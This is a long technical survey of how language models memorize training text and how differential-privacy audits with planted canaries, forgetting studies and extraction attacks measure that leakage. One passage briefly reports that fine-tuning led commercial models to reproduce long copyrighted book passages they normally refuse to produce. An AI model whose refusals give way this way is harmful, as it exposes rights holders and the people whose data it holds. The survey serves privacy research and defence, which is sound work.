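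Self-alignment measures how well a passage's own update lowers its loss. In plain gradient descent with a very small step, it would be 1. Pythia's optimizer, AdamW, divides each entry of the gradient by the typical size of recent gradients for that parameter, which changes the update's direction. Suppose a passage has the gradient (2, 1) and the typical sizes are 4 and 1. The passage contributes an update in the direction (0.5, 1), and the cosine between that direction and the gradient is 0.8.

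| Group | Self-alignment | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited (memorized, many copies) | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and falling until the end |
| Recollected (memorized, few copies) | About 0.25 | Near 0 |
| Controls (not memorized) | About 0.18 | Near 0 |

Each time a memorized passage appears in a batch, training moves the model towards it more efficiently than towards a control passage. Updates from other data partly undo this for recited passages but have little effect on recollected ones. Weight decay also counteracts the memorization of recited passages throughout training.

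Both effects were strongest in the model's lower layers. Eichin and colleagues also zeroed the parameters that had contributed most to memorization. Zeroing about two in every 100,000 parameters stopped the model from completing any of the 64 memorized passages, while loss on the controls rose by less than 0.1. However, they had chosen the parameters using the same 64 passages, and the result shows only that the original prompts no longer worked.

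### Predicting which passages will be memorized

If alignment matters, it should help predict which passages the finished model will have memorized. Eichin and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on measurements from a single checkpoint and tested it on passages it had not trained on, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through the run, the classifier was 84.4% accurate using only the loss and 90.6% accurate when it also used the measurements from the decomposition. With both, its accuracy reached 96.1% by step 40,000. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the extra measurements helped more, raising accuracy at step 10,000 from 77.3% to 88.3%.

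These percentages come from only 128 passages, so the gain from 84.4% to 90.6% is eight passages. Half of the 128 were memorized, a much larger share than a developer would face. If 1% of passages were going to be memorized and a classifier were right 90% of the time for both kinds, only about one in twelve of the passages it flagged would be memorized.

The measurements are approximate too. Pythia's developers did not release the optimizer's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues left out momentum and estimated the typical gradient sizes. They also simulated an update at each checkpoint instead of reconstructing the real ones. When they repeated the 32-token test on passages from a public list of memorized text, 10% to 20% failed. They attribute this to small numerical differences between computer systems, which would mean that whether a passage counts as memorized can depend on the hardware.

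The results are still more encouraging than those from 2023, when Biderman and colleagues tried to predict memorization from partly trained models. They compared how much of the text Pythia had seen by the first of seven checkpoints was extractable at each checkpoint and at the end. The table gives some of their results for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

| Share of training completed | Of the texts extractable then, share extractable at the end | Of the texts extractable at the end, share extractable then |
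|---|---|---|
| 16% | 92% | 50% |
| 58% | 91% | 71% |
| 86% | 94% | 92% |

Half of the texts that were extractable at the end of training could not be extracted from the first checkpoint, although the model had already trained on all of them. Biderman and colleagues concluded that checkpoints were poor predictors of what the final model would memorize unless most of the training was complete.

The two studies are compatible. Biderman and colleagues used extractability at the checkpoint as the predictor, which can miss a passage until the model gets its last few tokens right. Loss and alignment show the earlier progress. But Biderman and colleagues also searched many millions of sequences, a much harder problem than sorting 128 selected passages, and nobody has shown that the newer method works at that scale.

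*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) reported that larger language models memorize faster and forget less. Eichin and colleagues agree about forgetting, because other data and weight decay worked less strongly against memorized passages in larger models, but their results contradict the claim about speed. The studies may disagree because Tirumala and colleagues counted every correctly predicted token as memorized, including tokens that a good model could predict without having seen the text.

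### How later training hides a record

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) is the original study of forgetting as a source of privacy. It defines a record as forgotten if a chosen attack succeeds no more often than a chosen rate a given number of steps after the model last trained on that record, so a record may count as forgotten under one attack but not under another.

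Researchers trained pairs of models, one with a set of extra records and one without, then continued training both on ordinary data and repeated the attack at intervals. In an image classifier that had trained on each extra image ten times, the precision of a membership attack (the share of records it labeled "member" that were members) took ten epochs to fall to about 65%. In a speech model, canaries (records inserted to test memorization) became 330 times harder to guess, on average, within 10,000 steps. After another 40,000 steps, they were almost as hard to guess as canaries the model had never seen. A language model with 110 million parameters forgot canaries within 10,000 steps, including those it had seen up to 100 times.

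Records faded more slowly if they were repeated often in training or were hard to learn. An image used once was harder to detect after 200 steps than an image used ten times was after 20,000 steps. Images used just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate stayed detectable longer than those used just after it, because the later updates were too small to mask the earlier change.

Later training hides a record's effect without erasing it. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with an attacker who knows all the other data and the order of the batches, and so can repeat the training with and without the record and see which result matches the real model. On a small classifier, this attack was still 97% accurate long after the record's last use. The record's effect was still in the parameters, but an ordinary attacker can't separate it from the effects of other data they don't know. This unknown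 data therefore has the same effect as the added noise that makes old traces fade in convex training.

For a model that only estimates a mean, Jagielski and colleagues prove how quickly this happens. They compare two runs that differ in a single early step, which used a record v in one run and its opposite, −v, in the other. After k further steps on randomly drawn data, the Rényi divergence of order λ between the two models is at most

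(2λ/k) · vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ describes how the data varies. The last factor measures how unusual the record is, much as gradient uniqueness does for gradients. Doubling the number of later steps halves the bound. A record three times as far from the average needs nine times as many steps to reach the same bound.

Fading isn't guaranteed for every kind of model. Jagielski and colleagues built an example with k-means, which sorts data into a fixed number of groups. One outlier determined which of two stable groupings k-means reached, and adding more data didn't change the result. An attacker could still detect the outlier with 97% accuracy.

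### Why repeated and rare texts differ

Jagielski and colleagues found that repeated records fade more slowly, while Eichin and colleagues found that other training data counteracts memorization more strongly for repeated passages. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Jagielski and colleagues stopped training on a record and measured how long its trace lasted, and a record with more copies starts with a stronger trace. Eichin and colleagues measured the effect of other data on a passage while copies of it could still appear in the training data.

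Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited passages need many copies because other data keeps overwriting them. They suggest that recollected passages need only a few because they occupy directions that other updates rarely disturb. A patient's unusual diagnosis might persist for the same reason, even if it appears in only one note.

Part of this pattern follows from how the passages were chosen, though. If a passage's loss stays steady over a long stretch of training, the changes to its loss must add up to zero. So if frequent copies keep lowering the loss, everything else must be raising it by the same amount, and if there are hardly any copies, everything else must have almost no net effect. A rare passage whose loss was raised by other data would probably have been lost before the end, and so would not appear among the recollected ones. The measurements therefore can't show whether passages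 need repetition because other data raises their loss, or whether repetition brings the model to a point where other data raises it.

### Does text from early in training fade most?

Jagielski and colleagues suggested that records seen early in a long run might gain some privacy at the expense of those seen later. Later evidence is mixed.

Tirumala and colleagues found that forgetting slows and then seems to stop. They trained models once on a batch of new text, resumed normal training and tracked the share of the batch's tokens that each model still predicted correctly. This share fell quickly, then levelled off at a floor that was higher for larger models. Repeating the batch before resuming normal training raised the floor by about one percentage point. The floor overstates how much the models remembered, because models also predict some tokens correctly in text they have never seen. Larger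 models predict more of these tokens, which may partly explain their higher floor.

Researchers have also changed their minds about whether the order of training data affects memorization. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that the Pythia team expected models to memorize data more often if they saw it later in training. The team's first tests found that order made no difference, but later studies with better methods supported the original expectation. Other work cited in *Position* found that models absorb text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, and that memorization rises sharply at the end. No theory yet combines these effects.

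One large training run suggests the opposite. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open multilingual models, describes a test in which the developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg books throughout training. The models appeared to memorize passages from the first 9 trillion tokens more strongly than those from the next 3 trillion. The report calls this only a potential effect, and the result may not apply to ordinary training because the developers used a method designed to limit verbatim memorization.

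The choice of texts can also make memorization appear to fade. *Train Once, Answer All* selected texts that an open model could complete at step 90,000 and then tested them at other checkpoints. The extractable share was highest at step 90,000. Texts chosen for passing a test at one checkpoint tend to do worse at others, because some of them only just passed. The passages that Eichin and colleagues studied have the opposite bias, because all the memorized passages came from a list of text extractable from the finished model. The sample therefore leaves out any passages that the model had memorized and then lost.

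### Text that becomes extractable later

Testing a record soon after its last use in training can miss the worst case, because the record may become easier to extract later. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on encyclopedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, each occurring exactly once. After every tenth of the training, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from the web and searched its output for the addresses.

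They sort the addresses into four categories.

| Category | First checkpoint after training on the address | A later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Extractable | Not yet considered |
| Retained | Extractable | Still extractable |
| Forgotten | Extractable | No longer extractable |
| Assisted | Not extractable | Extractable |

Assisted memorization accounted for up to a third of the total. Late in training, it was about three times as common as immediate memorization. Some forgotten addresses also came back. Borkar and colleagues saw similar patterns in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, and when they used legal documents instead of encyclopedia text.

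Whether these addresses became extractable depended on which data came next, not just on more training. Borkar and colleagues tested this by taking four of the addresses and repeating the relevant part of the training seven times with fresh data. The addresses became extractable in only about 36% of the trials.

The later text that made addresses extractable tended to contain similar names. Borkar and colleagues went back to the checkpoint before each assisted address appeared, removed later text that overlapped with the names in the address, and trained again. Of the 177 assisted addresses, 167 (94%) were no longer extractable. Some would probably have disappeared anyway, since fresh data alone had prevented extraction in about 64% of the earlier trials, but those trials covered only four addresses, so the comparison is rough. Overlap also predicted which addresses would surface. Among addresses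 that shared a first name, a simple classifier based mainly on overlap identified 87% of the assisted ones, and 94% of the addresses it picked were assisted.

A likely explanation is that a model has to start an address before it can finish one. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing "john." after some prompt, and then a 1 in 10 chance of continuing with one particular John's surname and domain, so the whole address has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If later training on other Johns raises the chance of writing "john." to 1 in 100, the whole address becomes ten times as likely, even though the model has learned nothing new about that person.

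Borkar and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts could miss memorized addresses, so some of the assisted addresses may have been extractable earlier with better prompts. Assisted memorization would then partly reflect addresses becoming easier to extract, rather than being newly memorized, though the person's address is exposed either way.

### How one person's data affects another's

The same study found that people's decisions about their own data can change the risk to others. Borkar and colleagues divided the addresses into ten equal parts and trained ten models, each on one more part than the last. When the models sampled each token from the 40 most probable, the researchers extracted 283 addresses from the model trained on all the addresses and 57 from the model trained on half of them.

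Much of this increase came from addresses that were already in the training data. Attackers could extract about 7.5 times as many addresses from the first part once the other nine had been added. In 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger dataset, the model trained on more data leaked more of the existing addresses. A person who agrees to share an email address may therefore make other people's addresses easier to extract.

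Removing some people's data from a training set can also expose other people's. Borkar and colleagues extracted all the addresses they could from a model, deleted them from the training data and trained again from the same starting model. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but others did. After four rounds, the same prompts produced no more addresses. Researchers had already found this pattern, called the privacy onion effect, in image classifiers.

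Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance differences between training runs, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the full data. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than those trained on the full data.

The original model already gave the newly exposed addresses a higher probability than the addresses that never appeared, so they had been close to extractable from the start. A developer who handles a deletion request could look for such addresses before retraining and test them again afterwards, because a test of only the deleted addresses would show complete success and miss the new exposures.

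### Recovery after fine-tuning

Later training can also bring back text that a model has apparently forgotten or that its developers have trained it not to repeat. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that large commercial models could produce long passages from copyrighted books after fine-tuning, although they normally refuse to do so. Fine-tuning on synthetic text brought back little.

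Such results leave open whether fine-tuning uncovers old information or helps the model make better guesses. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) helps to separate the two by comparing matched versions of GPT-2 Medium. One version had trained on the names and email addresses of 100 people and then on unrelated text. The other had not trained on those 100 pairs of names and addresses. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions in the same way and counted how many of the addresses each could produce.

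| Model | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen the 100 addresses | 42% | 63% |
| Had not seen them | 13% | 13% |

The second model could produce 13% of the addresses without having seen them, presumably because many addresses follow predictably from the person's name. Counting only the first model's correct addresses would therefore have overstated memorization. The difference between the two models is a better measure, and it grew from 29 to 50 percentage points. Fine-tuning made the model better at producing these addresses only if it had seen them before.

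Li and colleagues worked out the parameter changes on the model that had seen the addresses, then applied the same changes to the other model. This weakens the comparison, because the changes might have suited the first model better for reasons unrelated to what it had memorized. The matched test also covers only one small model.

Recovery was much weaker when people and secrets were paired at random, so that the name gave no clue to the secret. Li and colleagues also tested models after unlearning, here meaning training designed to suppress the target addresses. Later fine-tuning recovered almost nothing extra. Recovery stayed at 32.0% after strong unlearning and went from 71.0% to 71.3% after moderate unlearning. Only one attack failed, so this doesn't prove that unlearning removed the information.

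### What a clean test can miss

Evidence suggests that a patient's note can remain in a model even when a developer tests a checkpoint and fails to extract it. The model may be one or two tokens short of repeating the passage, or a different prompt may work. Later training on similar notes may make this one easier to extract, and removing other patients' notes may expose it.

If a model stops producing an unguessable secret, then produces it again after training on data that contains no copy of it or clue to it, the earlier checkpoint must have held some trace of the secret. Further training can change how easily an attacker extracts that trace, but it can't create information about a record from unrelated data. An outsider with the parameters can do this training, so the developer can't prevent recovery simply by leaving the released model unchanged.

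Borkar and colleagues recommend that privacy tests cover all the data in a model's training history, not just the data from the latest stage. A hospital that fine-tunes a model every month would need to test January's notes again after the February and March updates. To do so, it would have to keep those notes, or at least a sample of them, which creates another privacy risk.

A differential-privacy guarantee still holds after further training. Suppose a developer trains a model with DP-SGD at ε = 1 and later fine-tunes it on data unrelated to a particular record. The new model can depend on that record only through the old one, so fine-tuning cannot raise the record's ε, however someone chooses the new data. If the later data contains another copy of the record, the developer has to add the privacy loss from that copy to the total.

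## Planting test records to measure leakage during a run

When an attack on a real record fails, the developer can't tell whether the record is safe or the attack is weak. Planted test records, called canaries, give clearer evidence because the auditor controls whether the model trains on them. In a privacy audit, the auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, and later tries to guess from the model which canaries were included. If the guesses are right more often than a claimed ε allows, the claim is false.

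### From correct guesses to a lower bound

A fair coin starts the auditor at 50–50, so with δ = 0 the long-run success rate p can be at most 1/(1 + e^−ε). Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the auditor guesses 100 coins and gets 90 right. Some of those guesses may have been lucky, so instead of using p = 0.9, which would give ε ≥ 2.2, the auditor uses the lowest success rate that would produce 90 or more correct guesses at least 5% of the time. That rate is about 0.84, so ε is at least about 1.6 with 95% confidence.

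| Correct guesses | ε without allowing for luck | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 of 100 | no limit | 3.5 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | no limit | 5.8 |

The number of guesses limits how large an ε an audit can demonstrate. With 100 guesses, even a perfect score shows only that ε ≥ 3.5, so the audit could never expose a false claim that software satisfies ε = 4.

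### Many coins in one training run

An auditor who tests only one canary per training run gets one guess per run and has to train hundreds of models. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) train only one model, using a separate coin toss for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data.

These guesses may not count as separate tests, because all the canaries shape the same model. If 1,000 records change together, the guarantee for the group weakens to 1,000ε. Steinke and colleagues avoid this problem by considering one coin at a time. Suppose the auditor already knows the model and all the other coins. The remaining coin decides only whether one record is included, so the ordinary guarantee applies, and a guess about it is right with probability at most 1/(1 + e^−ε). Because this holds for every coin, the total number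 of correct guesses can't tend to be higher than it would be if the guesses were independent and each had this success rate. A non-zero δ adds a correction, which is usually small.

The auditor can get a stronger bound by guessing only whether the canaries with the most extreme scores were included in training. If the auditor guesses for all 1,000 canaries and gets 600 right, the lower bound on ε is only 0.3. If the auditor guesses for just the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring canaries and gets 90 right, the bound is 1.6.

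The auditor has to fix the number of guesses before looking at the coin flips that decided which test records were included, because trying several numbers and publishing the highest bound can inflate it. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, report that Steinke and colleagues chose the number this way. Liu and colleagues did the same in their own tests.

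### What the auditor can see

In a test on CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues demonstrated ε ≥ 1.8 for a run with a proved bound of ε ≤ 4. Their auditor saw the model after every update. The same method works for an auditor who sees only the final model, but it usually gives much lower values of ε.

Liu and colleagues studied this second auditor using 5,000 canaries, half of which were among the 47,500 training images. The usual attack, which ranks canaries by how well the model predicts them, gave an average lower bound on ε of only 0.21. Because some images are easy to predict even without training on them, Liu and colleagues trained another network on held-out images to estimate the score each canary would get if the model had never seen it. Comparing the real score with this estimate raised the bound to 0.25. In a smaller test, where all 20,000 training images were canaries, the bound rose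 from 0.10 to 0.27.

Only the attack changed in these comparisons, so the models leaked the same amount in both cases. In the smaller test, a developer who had tried only the usual attack would have detected about a third of the leakage that the better attack could reveal.

### Using the whole score

An audit can also lose evidence when it turns scores into guesses. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) found that the 2023 method's estimate stays below the true ε even for simple Gaussian noise, however carefully the auditor tunes the method. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores directly instead of turning them into guesses.

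Their auditor sees every noisy gradient in DP-SGD. At each step, the auditor measures how far it points in the direction of the canary's own gradient, then adds up the results over all T steps and divides by √T. In units of the clipping threshold, with noise multiplier σ and sampling rate q, the scores follow these distributions:

- without the canary: a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ²
- with the canary: approximately a bell curve with mean q√T and variance σ² + q(1 − q)

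In one of their runs, T was 2,500, q was 0.0819 and σ was 2.62. Including a canary therefore raised its average score by 4.1, or about 1.56 standard deviations. An auditor who guessed "in" for every score above the midpoint would be right 78% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of only 1.3, even with unlimited canaries. Guessing only on canaries with extreme scores helps, but leaves the other canaries unused.

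Agrawal and colleagues fit one bell curve to the scores of the canaries in the training data and another to the scores of those left out. They then report the smallest ε implied by any pair of curves consistent with the scores at 95% confidence.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries, which lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. They also introduced three errors into the training software, which still reported ε = 8. An audit detects an error if its lower bound on ε exceeds 8.

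| Error | True ε | 2023 method | Later method using trade-off curves | Bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping threshold | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice the planned number of steps | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the reported sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The 2023 method caught none of the three errors, while the bell-curve method caught all of them. It also gave better bounds with 100 canaries than the other methods did with nearly 2,500. It remained stable with as few as 50 steps, which would help someone who wants a reading early in training.

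The higher bounds depend on an extra assumption about the shape of the curves. The audit used δ = 10⁻⁵, and 5,000 canaries are too few to measure what happens once in 100,000 cases, so the method infers those rare cases from the shape. This is reasonable for DP-SGD, because Agrawal and colleagues calculate that the error in the shape is far smaller than δ, and the scores of absent canaries closely matched the theory. But an unforeseen software fault could change the shape. The 2023 method doesn't assume any shape, but its bounds are weaker.

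### Canaries that interfere with each other

If two canaries are nearly identical, training on one also lowers the model's loss on the other. The auditor may then see a low loss on both, although only one was in the data. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* identifies this interference as the main barrier to auditing with a single run.

Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, work out the effect for linear regression. Adding a canary with features x₁ changes the loss on another with features x₂ by an amount proportional to

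x₁ᵀ K⁻¹ x₂

where K describes how the training data varies. Gradient uniqueness has a similar form, but it compares a record with itself. Here the result is 0 if the two canaries are unusual in unrelated ways.

The IBIS method starts with training images that each strongly affect the model's score on that image but barely affect its scores on the others. It then adjusts the pixels to make each image, or canary, easier to detect, with a penalty when the network's inner layers represent two canaries similarly. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced interference between canaries about tenfold and raised the true positive rate from 11% to 31% at a false positive rate of 5%.

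| Canaries (CIFAR-10) | True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate | Time to create them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5% | – |
| Mislabelled images | 22% | – |
| Earlier optimized images | 15% | 96–120 hours |
| IBIS | 31% | 1.2 hours |

On CIFAR-100, IBIS reached 35%, only slightly better than the 33% for mislabelled images. In an audit of differential privacy, it performed about as well as the earlier optimized images. Results also varied from run to run. The lowest of 15 IBIS results on CIFAR-10 was 17%, and a developer would normally have only one result. Dagréou and colleagues acknowledge that audits with many runs remain stronger.

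### Canaries for language models

The choice of canary matters for text too. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned the language model Gemma 3 12B on emails from the energy company Enron. They planted 3,000 canaries and held out another 3,000 for comparison. They detected canaries by measuring how much fine-tuning raised the probability the model gave to each canary's text.

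A related model generated the canaries at a high temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often, so the text is strange but still resembles language. These canaries were easier to detect than real emails, filled-in templates of personal details or text built from rare word pairs. Completely random tokens were also harder to detect unless the target model saw them 30 times. Less extreme temperatures worked best for a different attack, which tried to make the target model complete a canary's last 10 tokens.

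In some tests with differential privacy, the new canaries leaked while every other kind gave a μ (the shift in standard deviations) below 1.35. A developer who had used one of the other kinds could have concluded that the model leaked little. Mitchell and colleagues therefore warn that a low audit result is necessary for calling a model private but often not sufficient.

A high result also needs careful interpretation. Each canary appeared ten times in the main experiment, so the figures describe the risk to text repeated that often. The reported μ is an estimate because it is the highest value over many thresholds, although Mitchell and colleagues give confidence intervals.

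A canary measures only its own leakage. If it shows that ε ≥ 1.6, the training procedure can't have a lower ε, because the guarantee has to cover every possible record. But this doesn't show that any real patient's note leaked. And even if the test detects no leakage from the canaries, a note about a rare disease may still be exposed.

Canaries also alter the model. In Mitchell and colleagues' main experiment, canaries replaced 6.4% of the training emails. Invented patients might even make real ones easier to extract, since Borkar and colleagues found that emails with similar names can have this effect. A developer could train a separate model with canaries and release one without them, but the audit would then cover a different run from the released model's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the run that produces the final model.

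### Auditing without planting anything

Outsiders can't plant canaries in a model that is already trained. They may know some records that were in its training data and others that were not, but the records were not assigned to these groups at random. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. Suppose the known members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023. Anyone can separate many of them by vocabulary and topic without using the model. An ordinary audit would count this success as leakage even if the model had learned nothing, a problem statisticians call confounding.

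To correct for it, Cebere and colleagues estimate each record's propensity score π, the probability that it was a member given only its content. One correction reduces the demonstrated ε by the largest advantage that content could give on any record. If π ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the reduction is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. This correction is safe, but it often leaves none of the demonstrated ε.

The other correction adjusts each guess separately. It randomly discards some correct guesses, keeping each with probability

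min(π, 1 − π) / max(π, 1 − π)

A correct guess always counts when π = 0.5, but it counts only a quarter of the time when π = 0.8 and about 1% of the time when π = 0.99. The audit therefore relies mainly on records whose content reveals little.

Cebere and colleagues used this correction to follow one GPT-2 model through fine-tuning on encyclopedia text. They used text from a separate GPT-2 model as the non-members.

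| Epoch | μ without correction | μ with correction (range over six estimates of π) |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17–0.21 |
| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50–0.58 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67–0.76 |

Most of the apparent leakage disappeared, but the rise over time remained. The records were the same at every epoch, so differences in their content alone can't explain the rise. The exact values are less certain, because the bound can be too high if the estimated propensity scores understate how easily content separates the two groups. An auditor can sometimes detect errors in these scores but can't prove that the scores are correct.

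The method needs members and non-members with similar content. When Cebere and colleagues compared Enron emails with emails from a spam collection, content alone separated them with an AUC of 0.98, and the corrected bound fell to zero. Even a standard test set may differ too much from the training set. In a collection of wildlife photographs, content separated the two with an AUC of up to 0.85. Near-duplicates can instead hide memorization. If the test set contains the frame taken just after a training photograph, the model may handle both equally well.

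### Reading the audit repeatedly

A bound at 95% confidence can be too high 5% of the time. If an auditor reads three checkpoints, the chance that all three bounds are correct could be as low as 85%. With 100 independent readings, at least one error would be almost certain. Readings from one run share the same coin flips and come from similar models, so the chance of at least one error is lower than it would be for independent readings, but it still grows with each reading.

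Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026) use a simple simulation in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* to show how repeated testing can produce false findings. They drew numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and tested after each draw whether the mean differed from 0, accepting a 5% risk of error each time. By the 200th draw, about 24% of the simulations had produced a false finding, and all of them eventually would if the testing continued forever.

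The simplest correction divides the 5% among all the planned readings. For 100 checkpoints, each reading gets 0.05%, and the chance of any error stays below 5% however closely the readings are related. An auditor who doesn't know how many checkpoints there will be can give reading number k a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than 5%.

| Reading | Permitted error | Bound from 90 of 100 correct | Bound from 900 of 1,000 correct |
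|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 5% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| One of 100 planned | 0.05% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| The 100th, with no planned end | 0.0005% | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The correction weakens the bound only slightly when the audit has many canaries. But a bound from the 40th checkpoint applies only to observers who have that checkpoint, and later training may have reduced how much the final model leaks.

Sequential tests let an auditor check the result after every new piece of evidence. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) uses one that multiplies non-negative numbers measuring the evidence against a privacy claim. For example, if a developer claims ε = 1.1 with δ = 0, the claim allows at most 75% of canary guesses to be right. The auditor starts with 1 and multiplies by 1.2 after each correct guess and by 0.4 after each wrong one. At a success rate of 75%, the average factor is 0.75 × 1.2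 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1, so if the claim is true, the product doesn't grow on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can reject the claim as soon as it does. If 90% of the guesses are right, the product reaches 20 after about 41 guesses.

Kutta and colleagues test a privacy claim against a curve of permitted error rates, which covers every pair of ε and δ at once. Their auditor keeps collecting outputs and rejects the claim when the measured error rates fall far enough below the curve. The margin keeps the chance of ever rejecting a true claim at about 5%. The test needs only slightly more outputs than the best fixed-size test, which an auditor couldn't choose without knowing how large the violation was. On simple benchmarks with small ε, it found faulty software with about 10% to 25% of the outputs that *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* needed.

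Both tests assume that the auditor is collecting more evidence about the same procedure, either by running it again or by scoring more canaries on one model. Checkpoints break this assumption because the model changes between readings while the coins stay the same. Once the auditor has seen how a coin landed, guessing it again at the next checkpoint adds no evidence.

An auditor who can wait should therefore keep all the coins hidden until training ends, base the guesses on every checkpoint, and test once. A monitor that must react during training could reveal the coins in groups, such as 50 of 5,000 at each of 100 checkpoints. With δ = 0, the limit derived by Steinke and colleagues still applies to each new guess, even when the auditor already knows the earlier coins, so the auditor can carry the product from one checkpoint to the next.

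This works poorly if leakage starts late. While the model leaks nothing, only half the guesses are right, so the product typically falls to about one hundred-millionth after 50 guesses and would take far too long to recover once leakage began. The auditor can start a new product at every checkpoint, but to keep the overall error at 5%, each must reach 2,000 instead of 20. If 90% of guesses were right from then on, the alarm would go off after about 105 guesses, or just over two checkpoints.

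## What a monitor running during training would have to detect

Canaries can show that a training procedure leaks, but not which patient's note is at risk, why, or who could exploit it. To answer those questions, a monitor would have to watch for at least five problems, and a signal that detects one can miss the others.

| Problem | Signal that could show it | Signal that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
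| A few records become much more exposed while the average stays flat | Each record's loss or gradients over time | Average attack accuracy |
| Noise, clipping or sampling doesn't match what the privacy accountant assumes | Measurements of the real noise, gradient lengths and batches | The accountant's own ε |
| A text returns after a clean test | Repeated tests of old records, including the probability the model gives them | One pass-or-fail test soon after the record's last use |
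| One group's data exposes another's | New tests of existing records whenever data arrives or leaves | Tests of only the added or deleted records |
| A checkpoint is about to reach a new observer | A log of who holds which versions | Any measurement of the latest model alone |

### A few records among many

If the attack advantage rises from 0 to 0.8 for 1,000 records out of a million, the average rises by only 0.0008. Averages are more useful when a model memorizes most of its data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on GPT-2-XL during fine-tuning on news articles. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack's true positive rate was 54.1% after one pass through the data and 90.2% after three. The gap between training loss and test loss also widened between those passes. The paper suggests using the attack as a live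 monitor as future work.

A monitor that tracks single records must also track the right quantity. Abdelghafar and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to seven points. One point has the highest gradient uniqueness because it pulls the line the opposite way from the rest. But three other points lie closer to the line, so they have lower loss. A monitor that treats low loss as the sign of exposure would rank all three as more exposed than the point with the highest gradient uniqueness.

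### Software that doesn't match the accountant

The privacy accountant calculates ε from the settings, so it reports the same number even if the code doesn't follow them. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, software with a true ε of 22 reported 8.

A monitor can check whether the code adds noise and samples records as intended. In a model with a million parameters, it can estimate the noise's standard deviation to within about 0.07% from a single update, so noise at half the intended level would be obvious after one step. With Poisson subsampling at a rate of 1%, a record appears in about 100 of 10,000 batches, give or take 10. If every record appears exactly 100 times, the program is shuffling the records instead of sampling them independently, which Chua and colleagues showed can make the true ε far higher than the reported one.

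Other mismatches are harder to find. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines the step that divides the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size. Many programs divide by the expected batch size, which depends on the number of records in the dataset. Adding one record to a dataset of 1,000 therefore shrinks the noise in every parameter by about 0.1%. That change is too small to detect in one parameter, but it can be measured across a million. If every batch contains all the records, one update reveals the added record as clearly as a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations would, however large the noise multiplier is. Dividing by a constant chosen without looking at the data would remove this leak.

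Wang and colleagues audited four published methods, three of which use Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD. All four leaked more than the usual analysis allows. The audits used small datasets, where the effect is largest. In a draft guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) recommended using well-tested libraries, but developers who do so still need to check that the library's code matches the proof.

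Canaries may not reveal such faults. An audit that measures movement only along a canary's gradient would miss a small change in the overall scale of the noise. In 2025, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* described audits with very few training runs as largely ineffective at finding bugs in complex systems. The newer bell-curve audit detected all three errors that Agrawal and colleagues planted, but each error at least doubled the number of steps, the sampling rate or the relative size of a record's contribution.

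### Changes that start with other people's data

Later training data can make an old text easier to extract again, even if training no longer uses the record it came from. Tracking that record's gradients won't detect the change, because their running total stays the same. The monitor has to keep testing the model on the old text. The probability the model gives to the whole passage is more informative than an exact match because it can rise well before the match succeeds.

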